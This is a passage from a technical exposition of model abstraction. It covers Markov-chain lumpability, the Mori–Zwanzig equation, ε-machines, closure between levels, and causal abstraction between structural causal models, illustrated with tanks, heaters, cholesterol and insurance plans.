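If φ doesn't satisfy these conditions, the model state is more like an observation than a state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats the grouped MDP as a partially observed one, in which the agent receives only φ(s). Atay, Banisch and colleagues note in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) that the grouped process can then acquire memory, so that past blocks help predict the next one, or look random although the underlying dynamics are deterministic.

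They also show how the two symptoms add up. Measure information about the next block in bits, as an average reduction in uncertainty, and suppose that the observer already knows the present block. Then

what the micro-state adds = what past blocks add + what the micro-state still adds once past blocks are known

The first term on the right is the memory of the grouped process, and the second is detail that no record of blocks can recover. In the coin-like chain, the micro-state adds one bit, all of it unrecoverable. In another example from Rosas and colleagues, a system cycles through its states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. With the blocks {1,2} and {3,4}, the present block leaves the next one completely uncertain, but the last two blocks determine it. The micro-state again adds one bit, but here past blocks supply all of it. In the altered four-state chain, the micro-state adds only about 0.06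 bits on average, and past blocks supply part of that.

*Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) studies grouped processes in which the probabilities for the next block depend only on the last k blocks. A model of such a process only needs to include those k blocks in its state to be exact. For a robot, this larger state is still a function of the micro-state if the control program stores those blocks, because the micro-state includes the program's memory. No fixed k gives an exact model of the altered four-state chain, because every further step in {1,2} slightly changes the prediction.

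### The Mori–Zwanzig equation

Physicists describe the same kind of failure in continuous time with the Mori–Zwanzig equation, which Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed in the 1960s. It expresses the exact rate of change of the coarse variables as the sum of a Markov term that depends on their present values, a memory term that depends on their past values, and a noise term that depends on the initial values of the omitted details.

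A cooling metal ball shows where the terms come from. Let x be the ball's average temperature above that of the room, and let y be how much colder its surface is than that average. Heat leaves through the surface, so the ball cools in proportion to x − y. This heat loss makes the surface colder than the inside, while conduction evens the temperature out. A simple model is

dx/dt = −kx + ky

dy/dt = cx − dy

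A real ball has many patterns of uneven temperature, and y here stands for the slowest to fade. Solving the second equation for y and putting the result into the first gives

dx/dt = −kx(t) + kc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−d(t−u)) x(u) du + k e^(−dt) y(0)

The three parts on the right are the Markov, memory and noise terms. The third counts as noise, though nothing in it is random, because someone who knows only x cannot know how uneven the ball was at the start.

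The memory term weights past temperatures by e^(−d(t−u)), which fades over a time of about 1/d. In a copper ball two centimetres across, uneven temperatures fade in about a tenth of a second, while the ball takes about twenty minutes to lose most of its excess heat to still air. The average temperature hardly changes within a tenth of a second, so the integral is close to x(t)/d and the memory term is close to (kc/d)x(t), which depends only on the present. This term is also tiny, because c is about the same size as k, and d is roughly ten thousand times larger than either. The noise term disappears within a second. This leaves dx/dt = −kx, Newton's law of cooling, so the average temperature has dynamics of its own to a very good approximation.

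A large baked potato in cold water behaves differently, because its inside takes ten minutes or so to even out while its skin cools much faster. Two potatoes with the same average temperature can then lose heat at different rates, if one has just entered the water with a hot skin and the other has been there long enough to have a cool skin around a hot centre. A model that describes the potato only by its average temperature would therefore need that temperature's history, as well as its current value, to predict the cooling.

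The equation is exact, but it doesn't simplify anything by itself, because computing the memory term generally requires solving the dynamics of the omitted details. It is useful when those details relax much faster than the coarse variables, because a modeller can then drop or approximate the memory term.

### States built from histories

Computational mechanics, which Crutchfield and Young began in 1989, constructs states from the process itself, whereas lumpability tests blocks chosen in advance. Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. The causal states and the transitions between them form the ε-machine of the process. According to *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025), the ε-machine is unique and is the smallest representation in which the present state and the next observation determine the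 next state.

Causal states always have the Markov property, even if the observations don't. Two histories in the same causal state give the same predictions, and they still do after the same observation is added to both. So the present causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state. The present causal state also determines the probability of each possible next observation, so the rest of the past doesn't affect the probabilities for the next causal state.

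For the coin-like chain, an observer who sees only blocks finds a single causal state, because no history changes the prediction. The four-state cycle has four causal states, one for each possible combination of the last two blocks. The altered chain has infinitely many, because each further step in {1,2} leads to a different prediction. The construction always yields a state with its own dynamics, but that state may be no simpler than the system it summarises. Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle to using the theory in practice is the difficulty of estimating large ε-machines from data.

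### Closure between levels

Rosas and colleagues use causal states to compare a detailed process with a coarse one. They start from how software relates to hardware. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the details of the transistors. They give three conditions under which a coarse process is similarly self-contained.

- Informational closure: the history of the micro-states predicts the future of the coarse process no better than the coarse history does.
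- Causal closure: grouping micro-histories by what they predict about the coarse future gives the same states as grouping coarse histories by what they predict, with a one-to-one match between the two.
- Computational closure: each causal state of the detailed process belongs to exactly one causal state of the coarse process, so merging states of the detailed ε-machine gives the coarse one.

Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent. If the coarse state depends only on the present micro-state, either one also implies computational closure. Computational closure does not imply the other two, as the coin-like chain shows. Its grouped process is computationally closed because merging all the causal states of the detailed process gives the grouped process's single causal state. It is not informationally closed, because the micro-state predicts each next block perfectly and the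 grouped process's own past does not help predict it.

Linking informational closure to lumpability requires a chain whose probabilities are stationary, that can get from any state to any other, and that has no fixed period. For such a chain, lumpability in the strong sense implies informational closure. Conversely, a coarse process that is informationally closed and Markov comes from a lumpable grouping. The Markov requirement matters because the definition of informational closure lets an observer use the whole coarse history. The four-state cycle is informationally closed in this sense, although its blocks are not lumpable.

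Atay and colleagues use "informational closure" for a stricter condition, under which knowing the micro-state does not improve a prediction of the next block made from the present block alone. This version rules out the cycle. It is also closer to veridicality, because the function F_a takes only the present model state as input.

A coarse process can be closed and still be uninteresting. Rosas and colleagues point out that any part of a system that is pure noise is informationally closed. They handle such cases by looking at the ε-machine, which has only one state for pure noise. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) note that the single-state model satisfies consistency conditions in general. Liu and Zhang therefore also require the coarse description to improve on the detailed one in some stated respect.

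The definition of "causal closure" is also weaker than the name suggests, because it compares predictions. Rosas and colleagues say that it supports claims about interventions only if the micro-process is fully observed. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) report results that suggest caution about judging models by prediction alone. They tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, each with a valid high-level explanation and deliberately broken ones. Only causal measures reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only when the tests also included interventions on variables that the explanation left out.

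### Closure from symmetry

Exact closure requires many sums of probabilities to agree, which seems unlikely unless something, such as symmetry, forces them to. The Ehrenfest model describes n gas molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber holds z molecules, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, not on which molecules are in the left chamber, so the chain is lumpable. For 40 molecules, lumping reduces the number of states from about a trillion to 41.

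Swapping the labels of two molecules leaves the dynamics of this gas unchanged. Rosas (2025) proves in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* that if a group of transformations leaves all transition probabilities of a Markov process unchanged, then grouping together the micro-states that these transformations turn into one another gives an informationally closed process. Atay and colleagues had already derived a sufficient condition for lumpability from symmetry. Rosas adds that each smaller group of transformations within the full one gives a finer closed level, so a single system can have several nested closed descriptions.

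If one molecule is heavier than the rest and moves with a lower probability, the number of molecules in the left chamber is no longer enough to predict how that number will change, because the change also depends on whether the heavy molecule is among them. The dynamics are still symmetric under swaps of the light molecules, so the number of light molecules on the left and the location of the heavy one together give a finer description that is closed.

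Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks, whose on–off units settle into one of several stored patterns. The networks had 20 × 20 units and stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. Coarse variables derived from these symmetries, such as the evidence for each letter regardless of its orientation, predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size predicted theirs. The comparison supports the theory, but random groupings are a weak baseline. Comparing against groupings that an engineer chose for their predictive power would be a harder test.

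Symmetry can also help an agent that sees the system only through noisy measurements. Rosas proves that if the measurements and the initial probabilities respect the same symmetry as the dynamics, the coarse states and coarse measurements form a self-contained model of the same type as the original. For example, the agent can then update its beliefs about the number of molecules on the left without keeping beliefs about each molecule's position.

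## Consistency between detailed and simplified causal models

Lumpability concerns states and the probabilities of moving between them, but many simplified models consist of variables and equations that people use to predict the effects of interventions. For example, a detailed structural causal model (SCM) of a building's heating might have a variable for every heater and every thermometer, while a simplified SCM has only average power and average temperature. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) defines what it means for two such models to agree about interventions.

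### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues give each SCM a list of allowed interventions, which can leave out many that the equations would permit. In one of their examples, a room has two light bulbs and a window. The SCM has a yes-or-no variable for each bulb and another for whether the room is light. A person who can't reach the switch can still remove the bulbs, so the list leaves out setting a bulb to "on" and contains only four interventions: doing nothing, setting either bulb to "off", and setting both to "off".

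Interventions have a natural order, in which intervention i comes below intervention j if j makes every setting that i makes, and possibly more. For example, taking out one bulb comes below taking out both, because a person who has taken out one can take out the other without undoing anything. Doing nothing comes below every other intervention.

An exact transformation uses two maps. The value map τ is a coarse-graining map that takes values of the detailed variables X to values of the simplified variables Y. The intervention map ω takes each allowed intervention on the detailed model to an allowed intervention on the simplified one. For every allowed intervention i, the two models must agree:

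distribution of τ(X) under do(i) = distribution of Y under do(ω(i))

This is a version of the commuting condition for causal models with random outcomes. The definition also requires ω to be onto, so every allowed intervention on Y corresponds to at least one on X. Several detailed interventions may correspond to the same simplified one, as when different heater settings have the same average power. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if i comes below j, then ω(i) comes below ω(j).

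For some choices of τ, no simplified SCM is consistent with the detailed one. Every intervention on Y, other than doing nothing, fixes at least one variable. So if a detailed intervention changes the distribution of the simplified variables but leaves them all random, no intervention on Y matches it.

### Why ω must be onto and preserve order

If ω were not onto, the simplified model could include interventions that correspond to nothing in the detailed model, and the definition would not constrain its predictions about them. Rubenstein and colleagues call a model "rooted in reality" if its interventions correspond to physical procedures, actual or hypothetical. If ω is onto and the detailed model is rooted in reality, the simplified model is too.

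They show the need for order with a three-variable example that could describe a water tank. X₁ is the flow from a tap, X₂ is the flow through a drain, counted as negative, and X₃ is the change in the water level, which equals X₁ + X₂ plus noise. When nobody intervenes, a hidden common cause makes the drain let out exactly as much as the tap lets in. The value map keeps only the net flow, Y₁ = X₁ + X₂, and the change in level, Y₂ = X₃. In the simplified model, Y₁ varies as the tap's flow does, and Y₂ equals Y₁ plus noise. The following ω makes all the distributions agree:

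| Intervention on the tank | Resulting net flow | Counterpart in the simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Set Y₁ to 0 |
| Close the drain | The tap's flow | Do nothing |
| Close the drain and the tap | 0 | Set Y₁ to 0 |

This ω is onto, but it maps doing nothing in the detailed model to setting the net flow, Y₁, to 0 in the simplified model, and it maps closing the drain to doing nothing. The order requirement excludes this ω because doing nothing comes below closing the drain in the detailed model, but setting Y₁ to 0 does not come below doing nothing in the simplified model.

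If the simplified model allows doing nothing, the two requirements on ω guarantee that it maps doing nothing in the detailed model to doing nothing in the simplified one. Because ω is onto, it maps some detailed intervention i to doing nothing in the simplified model. Doing nothing in the detailed model is at or below i in the ordering, and ω preserves order, so ω must map it to an intervention at or below doing nothing in the simplified model. The only such intervention is doing nothing itself.

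This correspondence alone is not enough. In another example from Rubenstein and colleagues, the tap's flow is always 1 and the drain varies by itself. Closing the drain corresponds to setting Y₁ to 1, and closing both the drain and the tap corresponds to setting Y₁ to 0. Doing nothing in the detailed model corresponds to doing nothing in the simplified one, and the distributions agree. However, someone who has closed the drain can then close the tap too, whereas in the simplified model setting Y₁ to 0 contradicts the earlier setting of 1.

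### Leaving out variables

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that several common simplifications are exact. For example, a modeller can drop a variable that no other equation uses, because the remaining variables behave as before.

If the equations contain no loops, a modeller can also drop a variable that no allowed intervention sets, by substituting its equation into the equations of its effects. The noise terms of those effects then include the dropped variable's noise, so if it had two effects, their noise terms become correlated. Rubenstein and colleagues allow dependent noise terms because SCMs with independent ones can't always represent the result.

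### Averaging causes and effects

Their theorem about averages covers n causes W₁, …, Wₙ and m effects Z₁, …, Zₘ. Each effect Zᵢ is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise, where the weight Aᵢⱼ is the effect of one unit of Wⱼ on Zᵢ. The value map keeps only the mean of W and the mean of Z. The allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting all the causes, all the effects, or both. The simplified model is exact if every column of the matrix A has the same sum.

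Consider two heaters and two thermometers, where W is the power of each heater in kilowatts and Z is the warming at each thermometer in degrees. Let

A = [[1, 3], [2, 0]]

so that Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂ and Z₂ = 2W₁. Both columns sum to 3, which means that a kilowatt from either heater adds three degrees in total. Running only the first heater at 2 kilowatts, W = (2, 0), gives Z = (2, 4). Running only the second, W = (0, 2), gives Z = (6, 0). The mean power is 1 and the mean warming is 3 in both cases, and in general mean Z is 3 times mean W.

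Now change the last entry so that the columns sum to 3 and 4:

A = [[1, 3], [2, 1]]

Setting W = (2, 0) still gives Z = (2, 4), with a mean of 3, but W = (0, 2) gives Z = (6, 2), with a mean of 4. Both settings have a mean power of 1 but produce different means of Z, so "set the mean power to 1" no longer has a definite result. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute conflicting studies of total cholesterol and heart disease to the same kind of ambiguity.

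If every column sums to a, the general coefficient follows from adding up the effects of each cause:

mean Z = (1/m) Σᵢ Σⱼ AᵢⱼWⱼ = (1/m) Σⱼ aWⱼ = (na/m) × mean W

The last step uses the fact that the sum of the Wⱼ is n times their mean. In the first example, n = m = 2 and a = 3, so the coefficient is 3. The preprint by Rubenstein and colleagues omits the factor n in both the theorem and its proof, giving the coefficient as a/m, which would be 1.5 here. Beckers and Halpern (2018) include the factor when they restate the theorem in *Abstracting Causal Models*.

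The derivation also shows that the column condition is necessary. If the column sums aⱼ differ, mean Z equals (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼWⱼ, and moving power between two heaters whose columns have different sums changes mean Z without changing mean W. The column condition resembles the condition for lumpability, with total effects in place of total probabilities.

Consistency also depends on which interventions are allowed. Setting the first heater to 2 kilowatts while the second varies unpredictably changes the distribution of the mean power without fixing its value, so nothing in the simplified model can represent this intervention.

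### Systems that settle

An SCM can also describe where a system settles instead of how it changes over time. Rubenstein and colleagues consider variables that change in discrete steps according to

Xₜ₊₁ = AXₜ + E

where the noise E is random but stays the same at every step. They assume that A is a contraction, which means that each step brings any two possible states closer together by at least some fixed proportion. The system then settles, and the value map takes its whole history to its final state Y. Setting Xₜ₊₁ and Xₜ equal to Y and solving for each variable gives the equations of the simplified SCM:

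Yᵢ = (Σ AᵢⱼYⱼ + Eᵢ) / (1 − Aᵢᵢ), summed over all j other than i

For example, let

A = [[0.5, 0.2], [0, 0.5]] and E = (1, 1)

These numbers could describe two leaky tanks, one above the other, where X₁ is the number of litres in the lower tank and X₂ the number in the upper one. Each minute, each tank loses half its water and gains one litre from a tap, and a fifth of the water in the upper tank ends up in the lower one. The upper tank settles at Y₂ = 1/0.5 = 2 litres, and the lower tank at Y₁ = (0.2 × 2 + 1)/0.5 = 2.8 litres.

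To predict what happens when somebody keeps 5 litres in the upper tank, we replace the equation for Y₂ with Y₂ = 5. The equation for Y₁ then gives (0.2 × 5 + 1)/0.5 = 4 litres. This prediction is correct only if the upper tank stays at 5 litres throughout, which takes an extra 1.5 litres every minute. If somebody fills it to 5 litres once and then leaves it alone, the lower tank rises to 3.4 litres and then returns to 2.8. In the theorem, an intervention therefore fixes a variable at every time step. In practice, it is enough to keep the variable fixed from some point on and wait, because the effect of the starting amounts fades.

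The contraction assumption ensures that the system settles to a final state under every intervention on the list. Assuming only that the undisturbed system settles would not be enough. With A = [[1.2, −1], [0.5, −0.4]], the undisturbed system settles because the second variable counteracts the growth of the first. If an intervention holds the second variable fixed, the first generally grows without limit, and the simplified model has no final state to describe.

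The theorem also explains how two variables in an SCM can cause each other. Suppose a pump sends a fifth of the lower tank's water up to the upper tank each minute, as part of the half that the lower tank loses. The settled amounts then satisfy Y₁ = 2 + 0.4Y₂ and Y₂ = 2 + 0.4Y₁, so each appears as a cause of the other. The underlying process has no such loop, because each amount depends only on the amounts a minute earlier.

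### How differences between models can stay hidden

Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformations can relate models that are too different for either to count as an abstraction of the other. One reason is that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide the differences. For instance, suppose a model of dominoes and a model of the tides each allow only one intervention, doing nothing. The domino model assigns probability 1 to three pieces falling, and the tide model assigns probability 1 to high water at noon. If τ maps every domino state to high water at noon, the tide model is an exact transformation of the domino model. A similar map in the other direction makes the domino model an exact transformation of the tide model.

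To exclude such cases, they define a uniform transformation, in which the models must be able to agree whatever probabilities the detailed model gives to its background variables. They prove that, if the list of interventions is countable, this holds exactly when a further map τ_U takes each setting u of the detailed background variables to a setting of the simplified ones, such that

τ(M(u, i)) = M′(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every u and every allowed intervention i

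Here M(u, i) stands for the values that the detailed model computes from u under intervention i, and M′ stands for the corresponding values in the simplified model. Probabilities no longer appear, and the models must agree in every case, as Cohen's conditions also require.

A hand-picked list of interventions can also hide differences between models. For example, take two SCMs of a pair of lamps. In one, the second lamp is wired to follow the first, and the allowed interventions switch the first lamp on or off. In the other, the lamps are independent, and the allowed interventions switch both on or both off. If τ leaves all values unchanged and ω matches "first lamp on" with "both lamps on", and likewise for "off", then each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though the first lamp controls the second in only one of them.

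Beckers and Halpern grant that the models work the same way for the interventions on these lists. For an agent whose only control is a bar that switches both lamps together, either model would be veridical. The disagreement matters once the agent can unscrew one bulb, or wants to reason about doing so. The objection is therefore stronger against using exact transformations to define when one model simplifies another than against using them to test predictions for a fixed set of actions.

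In a third example, the "simplified" model contains an extra variable that changes every other equation when it is 0, but τ always sets it to 1. The simplified model then describes possibilities that the detailed one lacks. Requiring τ to be onto excludes this case.

### τ-abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern address the second problem by deriving the intervention map from τ. An intervention sets some detailed variables, and the others can still take any values. They apply τ to every combination of detailed values that remains possible. If the results are exactly the combinations of simplified values in which certain variables Y have the values y, the intervention corresponds to setting Y to y. Otherwise, the intervention has no counterpart.

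In the lamp example, τ leaves the values unchanged, so switching on the first lamp can only correspond to switching on the first lamp. The two models are no longer abstractions of each other.

A simplified model is a τ-abstraction of a detailed one if τ is onto, some onto map τ_U between background settings satisfies the equation above, and the interventions allowed in the simplified model are exactly the counterparts of those allowed in the detailed model. It is a strong abstraction if these conditions still hold when the detailed model allows every intervention that has a counterpart, and if those counterparts include every possible intervention on the simplified variables. The modeller then no longer chooses which interventions to allow.

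Beckers and Halpern give examples where the strong condition is too strict. In one, the detailed model's variables are an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the simplified model's are only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting only the mass still allows any combination of the two energies, since v and h are free, so under the definition it corresponds to doing nothing in the simplified model. But doubling the mass while v and h stay the same doubles both energies, so the models disagree. If every intervention has to set all three variables together, the simplified model is a τ-abstraction.

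The heaters have the same problem, although Beckers and Halpern classify the averaging example as a strong abstraction. The variables in that example can take any real value. If someone sets only the first heater, the mean power can still take any value, so the definition maps this intervention to doing nothing, even though it generally changes the mean. Bounding the variables would avoid the problem, because setting one heater would then narrow the range of possible means.

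In another example, a simplified model of a 100 × 100 pixel grid counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. These halves share a quarter of the grid, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be too. No intervention can fix one count and leave the other free to take any value, so the strong condition fails. Strictly, τ is not even onto unless the model excludes impossible pairs of counts. It could exclude them using the sets of permitted combinations that Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock later introduced.

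A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each simplified variable summarises its own group of detailed variables. The groups don't overlap, and they need not include every detailed variable. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with an example of 99 voters. The detailed model has a variable for each vote, and the simplified one has three variables that count the "yes" votes among groups of 33 voters. Setting one of these counts to 20 corresponds to fixing all 33 votes in that group so that exactly 20 are "yes", which can be done in more than 573 million ways.

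In Lorenz and Tull's version of the example, the background variable for each group still lists the dispositions of all 33 voters. The simplified model has fewer internal variables than the detailed one, but predicting a particular election with it requires just as much background information.

### Abstraction as a natural transformation

Natural transformations, which Cohen used to relate a model to physical actions, can also express these definitions. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, a causal model assigns a set of values to each variable in a graph and a probability rule to each mechanism. An abstraction has one map for each simplified variable. For every simplified mechanism, running the corresponding detailed mechanisms and simplifying the result must give the same probabilities as simplifying the causes and then running the simplified mechanism. Checking each mechanism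 separately is enough, much as checking basic actions was enough to cover all sequences of them.

The paper also identifies which simplified graphs can occur. A modeller may merge variables, or delete a variable and connect its causes to its effects, but may not delete a common cause of two remaining variables. Rubenstein and colleagues could drop common causes because they allowed correlated noise terms. For such cases, the paper uses a separate kind of graph that marks hidden common causes.

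Reversing the direction of the natural transformation gives another kind of abstraction. Its maps take each coarse value to a probability distribution over the detailed values it covers, and this distribution must not depend on the causes. For example, suppose advertisements affect how many people in a group vote "yes" but, given that number, not which people do. The number is then enough to describe the advertisements' effect on the group, even if its members started with different leanings. This resembles exact lumping, which also requires a single distribution inside each block.

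*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* leaves open whether exact transformations fit its framework. Lorenz and Tull cover them by distinguishing upward from downward abstractions. An upward abstraction maps specific interventions on the detailed model to interventions on the simplified one, as ω does, and they show that exact transformations are upward abstractions. A downward abstraction maps each type of question about the simplified model to one about the detailed model. For example, "What happens if we set this group's count?" becomes "What happens if we set these 33 votes?", with the values left open. Constructive abstractions are downward abstractions, and filling in particular values turns them into upward ones.

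Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each simplified mechanism must match a specific arrangement of detailed mechanisms. They say the definition in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, once corrected, describes this stricter relation. Interchange abstraction is a weaker relation, tested only with interventions that set variables to values the detailed model produces for some input. It is useful when testing arbitrary values is impractical, but it provides no evidence about values the model never produces.

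### Strong abstractions that are not constructive

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* gives counterexamples in which the simplified variables correspond to directions in a space rather than to groups of detailed variables. This situation often arises in research on neural networks, where a concept may correspond to a pattern across many units.

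A detailed model might describe a domino's position on a table by its distances x and y from two edges. The simplified model uses x + y, which measures how far the domino is along a diagonal, and x − y, which measures how far it is to one side. Each simplified variable depends on both x and y, so x and y cannot be divided into separate groups, one for each simplified variable, and the abstraction is not constructive.

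Whether the abstraction from x and y to their sum and difference is strong depends on which interventions the detailed model allows. It is not strong by Beckers and Halpern's definition, which requires every intervention on the simplified variables to have a counterpart in the detailed model. Setting x alone fixes neither the sum nor the difference, and setting both x and y fixes both, so no intervention corresponds to setting the sum alone. The paper presents its examples as strong abstractions without checking this requirement, and they don't convincingly refute the original conjecture.

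Lorenz and Tull define strong abstraction more broadly, allowing interventions on the detailed model that change its mechanisms in ways other than fixing individual variables. They prove that redescribing the detailed variables with a suitable reversible map and then applying a constructive abstraction gives an abstraction that is strong in their sense. The sum and difference of x and y fit this pattern, so strong abstractions under the broader definition need not be constructive.

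For a robot, the broader definition is more natural. The robot can push the domino along the diagonal until x + y reaches a given value while x − y stays the same. Physically, this is as ordinary as a push parallel to one edge of the table. It seems unusual only because somebody chose x and y as the detailed variables.

### Starting from physical actions

In all these frameworks, the detailed side is itself a causal model. Rubenstein and colleagues say this explicitly and deny that any model is correct in an absolute sense. If the detailed SCM wrongly predicts what happens when a heater is on, an exact transformation of it can make the same mistake.

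Cohen avoids this by comparing the model with the true effects T_a. But nobody knows T_a completely for a real table of dominoes, whereas anyone with two SCMs can compare them by calculation. Causal abstraction is thus easiest to apply when the detailed model is fully known, as Lorenz and Tull note it is for a trained neural network.

The two approaches are mathematically close. An SCM becomes one of Cohen's action models if the state consists of the background values and the current equations, an intervention changes the equations, and the process solves them. Beckers and Halpern's equation for uniform transformations then has the same form as Cohen's combined prediction for a single action, ψ(P(T_a(s))) = Q(F_a(φ(s))).

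SCMs and Cohen's framework differ in how they combine interventions. The settings in an SCM intervention all hold at once, so setting Y₁ to both 1 and 0 is a contradiction. Cohen's actions happen one after another, so an agent can set Y₁ to 1 and later to 0. The tank with the constant tap fails both tests, but for different reasons. In Cohen's framework, closing the drain and then closing both causes no contradiction. The tank fails because a net flow of 0 can mean either that the tap and drain are both open and cancel out, or that both are closed. Closing the drain changes the net flow to 1 in the first case and leaves it at 0 in the second, so no F_a can be right for both.

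They also treat time differently. Cohen's actions end before the process begins, but the prediction of 4 litres for the lower tank requires something to keep the upper tank at 5. An agent could fit a float valve that maintains the level while the process runs, or it could keep topping up the upper tank until the lower one settles, which makes the settling part of T_a. An action that fills the upper tank only once has a different T_a, although a careless modeller might describe both as "set the upper tank to 5 litres".

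Cohen's conditions do not specify how a model state divides into variables, and F_a can be any function on Z. They therefore apply more widely than constructive abstraction, but are less informative about how to bring about a particular change. A constructive abstraction identifies the detailed variables that determine each coarse one, so an agent that wants to change a single coarse variable knows which part of the system to act on.

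## Coarse values that cover states with different effects

A modeller who groups detailed variables must also choose how each coarse variable summarises its group, and a poor choice can leave the coarse variable without a definite effect. The standard example is total cholesterol, roughly the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) in the blood. Researchers once considered the total an important cause of heart disease, and they tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some studies found that a higher total increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. According to Rubenstein and colleagues, the results conflicted because LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it, so two diets can produce the same total but have opposite effects. The example comes from a 2004 paper by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines on ambiguous manipulations,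 which are instructions, such as "raise total cholesterol", that people can carry out in several ways with different results.

The following numbers are invented. A patient's risk score is LDL minus HDL, and the patient can follow one of two diets.

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any diet | 120 | 50 | 170 | 70 |
| Diet that raises LDL | 150 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Diet that raises HDL | 120 | 80 | 200 | 40 |

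Both diets raise the total by 30, but one raises the risk by 30 and the other lowers it by 30. A model of only the total and the risk has to predict a single risk for a total of 200, so it is wrong about at least one of the diets.

### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, discuss a requirement that rules out such cases, the abstract invariance condition. Informally, two detailed values may share a coarse value only if they have the same effects. More exactly, let v and v′ be two settings of the detailed variables with τ(v) = τ(v′). Then for every setting u of the background variables and every coarse variable Y,

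τ_Y(f_Y(v, u)) = τ_Y(f_Y(v′, u))

where f_Y stands for the equations of the detailed variables that Y summarises, and τ_Y is the part of τ that computes Y from them.

In the example, the pairs (150, 50) and (120, 80) have the same total. The equation for risk gives 100 for the first pair and 40 for the second, and τ leaves the risk unchanged, so the condition fails. This is the earlier test for whether a suitable F_a exists, applied to the equations of a causal model instead of to an action.

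The condition restricts how a modeller merges values. Xia and Bareinboim's *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) treats this as a separate step from merging variables. In their example, a food scientist first combines the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish into one variable, which loses no information if each value still lists the three amounts. The scientist then replaces each list with its total calories, at 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat. A dish with 9 grams of carbohydrate then has the same value as one with 4 grams of fat, which is harmless in a model of body weight only if the two have the same effect on weight.

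### Splitting the variable or restricting the interventions

Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that a model of heart disease has to keep LDL and HDL separate. With the invented numbers, a single variable for their difference, rather than their sum, would also work. Either remedy requires the modeller to know which detail matters and to have measured it. If a hospital recorded only total cholesterol, nobody can recover the LDL and HDL levels from its records.

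A modeller can also keep the total and restrict the allowed interventions, as exact transformations permit. Suppose the model covers only people with an HDL of 50 and diets that change only their LDL. LDL is then the total minus 50, so

risk = total − 100

If the model instead covers people with an LDL of 120 and diets that change only their HDL, then

risk = 240 − total

Each model is exact for its own kind of diet, but one predicts that raising the total is harmful and the other that it is beneficial. Two research groups that each tested one kind of diet could therefore reach opposite conclusions from accurate measurements. Publishing either equation without restricting it to the kind of diet tested would be a mistake, because a doctor might then apply it to a drug that changes the other component.

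### Averaging over the hidden detail

Cohen claims that defining actions on micro-states removes the ambiguity, but a modeller who must use a coarse variable may be unable to split it or restrict how people set it. For such cases, Xia and Bareinboim propose projected abstractions, which treat setting a coarse value as a random choice among the detailed values it covers.

Their main example involves two insurance companies and three plans. A data scientist calls plans 1 and 2 "cheap" and plan 3 "expensive", and wants to know how choosing a cheap plan affects the chance that the insurer approves a claim.

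| Plan | Share of customers at company A | Share at company B | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cheap) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 (cheap) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 (expensive) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The invariance condition fails because the two cheap plans have very different approval rates. To construct the projected abstraction, an algorithm splits the plan into a coarse value, "cheap" or "expensive", and a remainder that identifies the exact plan. The coarse value stays in the model as an ordinary variable. The remainder becomes a background variable whose probabilities are those of the detailed plans, given the coarse value and the plan's causes (here, the company). The equation for approval then recombines the two parts and works as before.

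At company A, four fifths of the customers with a cheap plan have plan 1. Setting the plan to "cheap" there gives an approval rate of

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

At company B the proportions are reversed, and the rate is 0.26.

Xia and Bareinboim considered simpler ways to choose the weights. One is to weight the plans by how common they are overall. If the companies have equally many customers, plans 1 and 2 are equally common overall, so this would give a rate of 0.5 at both companies, even though company A mostly sells the better plan. Another is to give each customer the cheap plan they would have had anyway. That rule doesn't cover customers who would have had plan 3. It also makes the claim depend on the unobserved reasons for a customer's choice of plan, which makes effects harder to estimate from data.

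They prove that the constructed model agrees with the detailed one on all observational, interventional and counterfactual questions about the coarse variables, such as whether a customer whose claim failed would have succeeded with an expensive plan. This agreement depends on interpreting "set the plan to cheap" as the random choice described above. The model is exact about the average but not veridical for choosing a particular plan. A customer of company A who chooses plan 1 has a 0.9 chance of approval, but the coarse model gives 0.74.

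### Answering questions from data

Constructing a projected abstraction in this way requires the complete detailed model. Researchers usually have only data and a causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which others. In the detailed insurance model, the company affects a claim only through the plan, so it makes no difference once the plan is fixed. In the coarse model, the company still matters, because "cheap" gives 0.74 at one company and 0.26 at the other. The coarse graph therefore needs a direct arrow from the company to the claim.

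Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such connections whenever a coarse variable merges values with different effects:

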